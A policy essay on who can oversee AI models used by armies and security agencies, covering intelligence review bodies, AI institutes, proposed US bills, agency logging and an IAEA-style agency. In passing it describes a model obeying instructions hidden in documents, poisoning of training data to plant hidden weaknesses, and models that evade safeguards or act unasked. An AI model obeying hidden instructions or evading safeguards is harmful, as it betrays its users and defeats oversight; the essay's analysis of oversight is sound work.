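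| AI Office | No, civilian side only | Limited | Yes, but not a ministry's copy | Yes, over providers | Yes | Some |
| EU national authorities | No, but policing is included | For some police files | Systems they supervise | Yes | Mostly | Some |
| CAISI | No, commercial models | Borrows experts | By agreement | No | Doubtful | Stopped in 2026 |
| AISI | No, research role | Some | By agreement, or open weights | No | Partly | Yes, on commercial models |
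| NSA | Partly, for cybersecurity | Yes | Own copies; others by agreement | Over agencies, not developers | No | Very little |
| US Congress | Yes, split among committees | Yes | On request or by subpoena | Yes, but slow | Varies with elections | Some |
| Courts | Yes, case by case | Some | What the parties produce | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| European intelligence review bodies | No, mainly intelligence | Yes | Agencies' files and systems | Some can | Yes | Partly |

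### Why clearance and independence seldom go together

An agency that owns a secret normally decides who needs to know it, so an outside body gets access on terms set by the agency it is supposed to check. Skilled people with clearances are also scarce, and most of them already work for security agencies or their contractors. CAISI's use of TRAINS is a sensible response to that shortage, but it makes the centre somewhat less independent.

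This results from how legislatures have written the rules, and they can write them differently. Congress did so for listed pathogens, so civilian inspectors could stop work at the US army's biodefence laboratory without an invitation. Several countries have done something similar for surveillance.

### Intelligence review bodies with binding powers

The Netherlands has gone furthest. Since 2018 many of the intelligence services' intrusive operations have needed advance approval from the TIB, an independent board of three. A second body, the CTIVD, reviews the services' conduct afterwards, including whether they meet their legal duty to use trustworthy algorithmic models. In 2022 its complaints branch ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets they had kept too long. Since 2024 the CTIVD has also been able to halt certain ongoing cyber operations, although the services can appeal to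 the country's highest administrative court.

In Germany, a council of six senior judges must approve much of the foreign intelligence service's bulk surveillance in advance. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister signs them. Looser rules introduced in 2024 cover less private bulk data, but British agencies still need a commissioner's approval for the categories they keep. The agencies wanted those rules partly to train AI, so an independent judge already has some say over what goes into their models.

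These bodies have clearance, access, independence and limited power to say no, but they have no mandate beyond the intelligence services. The CTIVD covers military intelligence, but an infantry unit's targeting tool and Tarnholm itself would normally be outside its reach. If the CTIVD found the hidden-instruction flaw in an intelligence service's copy of the model, it could object to the resulting breach of data rules but could not order Tarnholm to repair the public version. Secrecy law would probably also stop it from warning the AI Office in any detail.

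Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine national security and intelligence work in any federal department, including the defence ministry. It is entitled to see nearly all the relevant files, but its recommendations are not binding.

### Could they examine a model?

The lawyers and judges who dominate these bodies are good at deciding whether an operation is necessary and proportionate. But finding out how a model fails takes engineers, computing power and many repeated tests, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights.

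Even a court with security clearance and binding power can miss violations in a system much simpler than a general-purpose AI model. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, had allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records on strict conditions. In 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been checking new records against a list of about 17,800 phone numbers, only about 1,900 of which met the court's standard. The NSA's own review found that no one there had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton learned of the problem only when the government reported it. For several months afterward, he required the court's approval for most searches.

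Review bodies have since added some technical expertise. One of the TIB's three members is a technical specialist, as is one of the nine members of the French commission that reviews surveillance. Britain's commissioners have a technology advisory panel, and the American court can appoint outside technical advisers.

The French commission has even reviewed algorithms. French services may run automated searches of communications data for signs of terrorism, and the commission examines each search's design before the prime minister authorises it. This is encouraging, but such a search has settings that a reviewer can check against the authorisation, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list. It might also summarise a report correctly one day and leave out the crucial sentence the next. I have found no sign that any of these bodies has the staff to run tests like AISI's.

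### The network of government AI institutes

AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network of government AI institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members compare testing methods and have run joint tests of commercial and open models, including tests of AI agents. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

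The network is not based on a treaty and cannot compel anyone, so it does not cover military use. Secrecy limits it further. The United States shares intelligence with the United Kingdom that it would not share with Kenya, so allies will probably share the most sensitive test results bilaterally, if at all.

The network could still help indirectly. A defence ministry could run the network's published tests on its own copy of a model and compare the scores with the public version's. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk.

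### The Finnish–Norwegian call

In September 2026 Finland and Norway led a call for international control of the most advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had been signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the Commission's president when it was published on 21 September. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

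The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The call does not mention armed forces. Its demand that states and companies develop and use AI in line with international law would in principle cover an army. Evaluators who test a model before release would also learn something about any military version built on it. Another advantage of a capability threshold is that it applies regardless of who the customer is.

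But an institution that relied on companies' releases would miss a defence ministry's own model, and many of the changes that a ministry's further training made to a commercial one. Detecting either would require verification to cover classified computers, which the call does not ask for. The first list of signatories included none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which also have the oldest nuclear arsenals and the most experience of refusing inspectors.

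Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition. Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Negotiators would then have to decide whether an agreement should cover military AI, which the call left open. If they follow the precedent of the UN's scientific panel, whose mandate covers only the non-military domain, they will exclude it.

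## Which new arrangements have been proposed, and would they close the gap?

No single proposal would close the gap, but several could work well together. Some would make developers test a model before anyone knows who will use it. Others would bring outside reviewers into the security agencies, or at least have the agencies keep reliable records. American lawmakers put parts of these proposals into bills in 2026, but the bills mostly regulate companies rather than the government's own use of models.

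### Testing a model before anyone knows the customer

A developer often trains a general-purpose model before it knows who all its customers will be. A law could impose safety duties at that stage, requiring the developer to test the model and protect its weights whether a hospital or an army later uses it. In the EU, this would close the possible gap for models sold only to armies. Lawmakers could state in Article 2(3) of the AI Act that the national security exclusion does not affect the duties on models. If they also made those duties start before a sale, the Act would clearly cover the version that Tarnholm keeps for its own staff. The July 2026 amendments made neither change.

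The closest American text is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists five sponsors from both parties and shows the bill waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any further training by the developer. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an outside audit each year. The plan would have to explain how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The bill counts making a model available to any third party as deployment, so supplying one to the Pentagon would count.

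The bill leaves the same gap as California's SB 53 because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. The threshold is also too high to cover Tarnholm's public model.

Early tests may reveal little about the version an army uses, because a ministry could train the model further, remove its refusals and connect it to a targeting system. Developers can partly address this by also testing a version without safeguards and by testing again after they change the model. But neither step covers training that the ministry does itself.

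Government testers may also be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release a model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity, which is small. Removing the deadline would fix that problem but could delay a harmless model for months.

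### A separate model for the army

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that governments may need to keep military AI separate from commercial models. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal.

The first is ordinary people's personal data, which developers collect from the web or buy from data brokers to train commercial models. The same data is useful for surveillance and for choosing targets. A hostile state can buy access to a model, and attackers can sometimes recover training data just by studying the model's answers. Developers cannot reliably remove the data after training. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research in which attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone's data helped attackers reconstruct it.

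The second reason is security. Armies normally require traceability, a record of where each part of a system came from and who worked on it. No developer can provide this for a model trained on much of the web and adjusted with ratings from a large, scattered workforce. An attacker could plant text on pages that developers are likely to collect, or take a job rating answers, to give the model a hidden weakness that ends up in a military system.

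The security argument, which concerns traceability, is better than the argument about personal data. To show the harm that personal data can do, Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, AI systems that Israel used in choosing targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is a general-purpose model. All three were military systems, which makes them awkward evidence for building more systems just for the military. The traceability argument doesn't depend on such cases, because it follows from how developers build commercial models.

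Khlaaf and colleagues accept that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data. They ask governments to find out first whether such models would be more accurate or protect intelligence better.

Separation would be expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, which few defence ministries could afford. An army would also lose the benefit of shared safety work. Many outside researchers try to break a public chatbot, and a repair to the public version can often be adapted for the defence version, whereas a secret model has only its own testers. The best reply is that armies don't need a general-purpose model for every task. A small model trained only to recognise vehicles may do that job better and costs far less, but it couldn't summarise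 reports in thirty languages.

Separate models for civilian and national security use would simplify supervision, since each authority would oversee its own model and a flaw in one model would be less likely to affect the other. But they would widen the gap in the rules, because a ministry that trained its own model would be entirely outside the AI Act and would need its own binding rules.

The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put commercial AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

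### Outside assessors with clearances

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the classified threshold for dangerous cyber capability and decides which models pass it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements.

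The assessors would sit between the developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme that approves cloud services. Liu argues that the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with these agencies. They also don't depend on money from AI developers, because their agreements restrict outside work. The extra step would take time and money, and would have to fit into the 30 days that developers give the government, unless the government extended that period.

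However, the centres named in the proposal depend on the Pentagon's money. They could tell a developer that its model is dangerous without risking their income, but it would be harder for them to tell the Pentagon that its own version is unsafe. One remedy is for NIST or Congress to hire the assessors, who would then answer to a body that does not use the model in military operations. NIST, a civilian agency, already sponsors a research centre for cybersecurity. The NSA would probably resist, but federal rules already call for these centres to work objectively and in the public interest.

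Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". The criteria would describe the function an organisation performs, such as running critical infrastructure. Publishing them would require few resources, reveal no test questions and make favouritism easier to spot.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors instead. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the assessor could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to notify the commerce secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's licensing rules check an assessor's independence from the AI industry but not from security agencies. The assessor's right of access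 applies only to the developer, so it could not demand to see the Pentagon's copy of a model.

### A legal process for stopping a release

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models by sending it a letter. The FRONTIER Act would create a procedure for such emergencies:

1. The commerce secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
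2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supports it.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after a new finding, and must publish it, with redactions if necessary.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

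Under this timetable, an order served on 12 June would have given Anthropic until 22 June to request a hearing and the secretary until 22 July to rule. The government actually lifted its controls after 18 days. The bill bars ordinary court challenges until there is a final order, so Anthropic could have challenged an order that short only on constitutional grounds. Anthropic would mainly have gained a stated reason and a right to see the evidence.

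The government would also have had to meet a higher standard. An order requires an imminent risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A method of bypassing some of a chatbot's safeguards might not meet that standard.

To prevent more letters like the one in June, the bill makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary might get round this by citing, as the June letter did, the risk that a model would reach foreign military intelligence. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

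The procedure would do little about military use. An order would normally cover further-trained versions of the model, nominally including a defence version. But the order restricts the developer, and American courts usually presume that a law binding "persons" does not bind the federal government, so the Pentagon could probably go on using a copy it already had. The secretary could also write an order that stopped public sales but let deliveries to the Pentagon continue. Congress would hear of each order within three days, but the notices would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, not to those that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

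The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks, including much of California's SB 53. Californians would lose those state protections and get federal ones that a later Congress might weaken.

In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, such as a loss of control, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill fits poorly with NSPM-11, which bars vendors from being able to disable a military AI system without the government's approval. A switch that worked only with the Pentagon's consent would satisfy NSPM-11, but it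 would be a weak civilian check.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get. They had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

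The government has already shown that it can force a model off the market without a statute granting that power. Any power to block a model is open to abuse, which is easy to imagine after Anthropic's treatment in 2026, but a statute would at least make officials give reasons and set an end date for any order.

### Making agencies justify and record each use

European lawmakers could also limit the exclusion to cases where it is strictly necessary and proportionate, as ECNL proposed. For that limit to work, someone would have to check each claim to an exemption. An agency could record in advance what it wants to use a model for and why the civilian rules would interfere with that use. The system would automatically log requests, answers and approvals, and a review body with security clearances would read a sample of the logs.

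Civilian law already requires much of this record-keeping. A 2016 EU directive requires police databases to log who consulted personal data, when and why, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Military systems can keep such records too, as the monitor on the Pentagon's version of Claude showed, but no outsider has the right to read them.

Requiring officials to give a reason seems to change their behaviour. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI tightened its rules for searching foreign intelligence data for information about Americans. Staff had to opt in to include that data in a search, and more searches needed a written justification or a lawyer's approval. American intelligence agencies reported almost three million such searches in the year to November 2021 and about 119,000 in the following year. One huge batch connected with a hacking investigation inflated the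 first figure, so the rules explain only part of the fall.

Intelligence agencies would object that foreign spies would want to steal a complete record of their questions. Keeping the log on the agency's own network and requiring reviewers to read it there would reduce this serious risk. The AI Act already has a similar arrangement for the technical documents of some police systems. Soldiers also can't write a justification for every request during a battle. A commander could justify a category of use beforehand, such as summarising drone reports, and individual requests could then be logged automatically.

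Such a log might have shown whether a model contributed to the strike on the school in Minab, but it would not have prevented the strike unless earlier reviews had found the same kind of error.

None of the American bills described here contains this duty. The Biden administration's framework, which is no longer in force, came closest by requiring agencies to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses of AI.

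### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so lawmakers often attach other security measures to it. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to use the act to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

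A separate Senate bill would be a good fit for the defence act. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed it in October, and it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. Vincent reports that the companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

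This would partly fix the problem of two authorities that each have only part of the information. If a researcher found the hidden-instruction flaw in a contractor's public chatbot, the Pentagon would soon hear about it. But the reports go from companies to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon found the flaw first, the bill as Vincent describes it would not require the department to warn a hospital that used the same model. A small addition to the bill could require the Pentagon to send such warnings, with the secret details removed.

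Bills that Congress does not pass before its new term begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot see

Proposals for international inspection of AI often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

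Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find only 97 kg, the missing 8 kg is roughly what the agency assumes a state would need for one bomb. The method works because removed plutonium is no longer in the plant. It would not detect the theft of a model's weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

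Nuclear safeguards have their own national security exclusions. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers let inspectors into only some of their civilian sites and keep their weapons programmes closed. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. A state without nuclear weapons may also withdraw material from inspection for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must agree the arrangements with the IAEA, but under the standard agreement this "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

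The submarine rule, unlike the AI Act, requires the state to declare how much material it is removing from inspection and to return it to inspection when the military use ends. A similar rule for AI could require a defence ministry to tell a supervisor which version of Tarnholm's model it holds, but not what it uses the model for. The AI Office would then know which flaws to warn the ministry about.

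### An international agency for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would set safety standards for the most powerful models, monitor whether companies and states follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. A second agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that had not met the agency's standards.

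Focusing on chips avoids the problem of copying because chips, unlike weights, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related item on a comparable export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A useful register of chips could start with reports from six companies. Auditors could later send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to check whether they were being used for an undeclared training run, without seeing what they were computing.

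Some critics say that governments disagree about the danger, and Belfield replies that testing models will produce evidence. Others object that software is intangible, but Belfield notes that training the largest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. The chip agreement might also encourage smuggling and look like a club of rich countries. Belfield accepts both risks but points out that American export controls on chips already create them, and that the agreement would give excluded countries a way in. China would probably stay outside at first, and Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

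The plan depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better methods made large data centres unnecessary. The plan is also better suited to overseeing how developers build a model than how an army uses it. Further training on military material may take only a small fraction of the original computing, and a ministry could do it on too few machines to attract an inspector's attention.

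Nuclear history also suggests that states would keep their military data centres closed. The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve "any military purpose". Belfield's proposed agency would instead try to prevent *unsafe or insecure* development and use, so its mandate would not rule out military AI. This makes the agency easier for armed states to accept, but its inspectors would still need permission to enter a military site. The Finnish–Norwegian call also leaves open the question of access to military sites.

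### Which proposals fit together?

The six tests from the previous section show where each proposal is weak.

| Proposal | Mandate over both domains | Cleared staff | Access to the model | Power to compel | Independent of security users | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the model | The model, but not its military use | Not for most tests | The developer's versions | Over developers | Yes, with a civilian regulator | Yes, with redactions |
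| Separate military models | No, splits the domains | The ministry's own | The ministry's own | None added | No | None added |
| Cleared research centres | Commercial models, for cyber risks | Yes | Before release | No, advice only | No, unless a civilian body hires them | Partner criteria only |
| Emergency orders | Developers, but not federal use | Can draw on other agencies | Through the developer | Yes | Partly, since a cabinet member decides | Final orders |
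| Justify, log and review | Security side only | Yes | Yes, including logs | Only if reviewers can stop a use | Yes, with an outside reviewer | In summary |
| International agency | Only if states open military sites | Only if states agree | Mainly chips and data centres | Through chip supply | Partly, since member states control it | Probably some |

The strongest combination would require developers to test each model before release and agencies to log what they do with their own versions. An assessor with security clearance would compare the test results with the logs and pass on warnings. Emergency orders would be a last resort for a model too dangerous to leave on the market.

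Suppose a defence ministry finds the hidden-instruction flaw in its version of Tarnholm's model and classifies the result. The assessor reads the log and writes a short notice that the model may obey instructions hidden in documents, leaving out where the ministry found the problem. Tarnholm repairs the public version, and the police know to stop feeding suspects' files into their tool until it is repaired too. The US nuclear weapons agency's list of warning signs for Anthropic worked similarly.

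Separate military models fit badly into this combination because it depends on shared testing, which they would not undergo. Governments could still use them for narrow tasks where traceability matters most, such as controlling a weapon, and use commercial models for everything else.

Congress has the power to create the whole combination. The EU could impose the duties on models and might be able to set up an assessor, but it could not force its 27 member governments to open their defence logs. A few willing states could start by giving the assessor access to their logs, perhaps as a condition of buying a model together.
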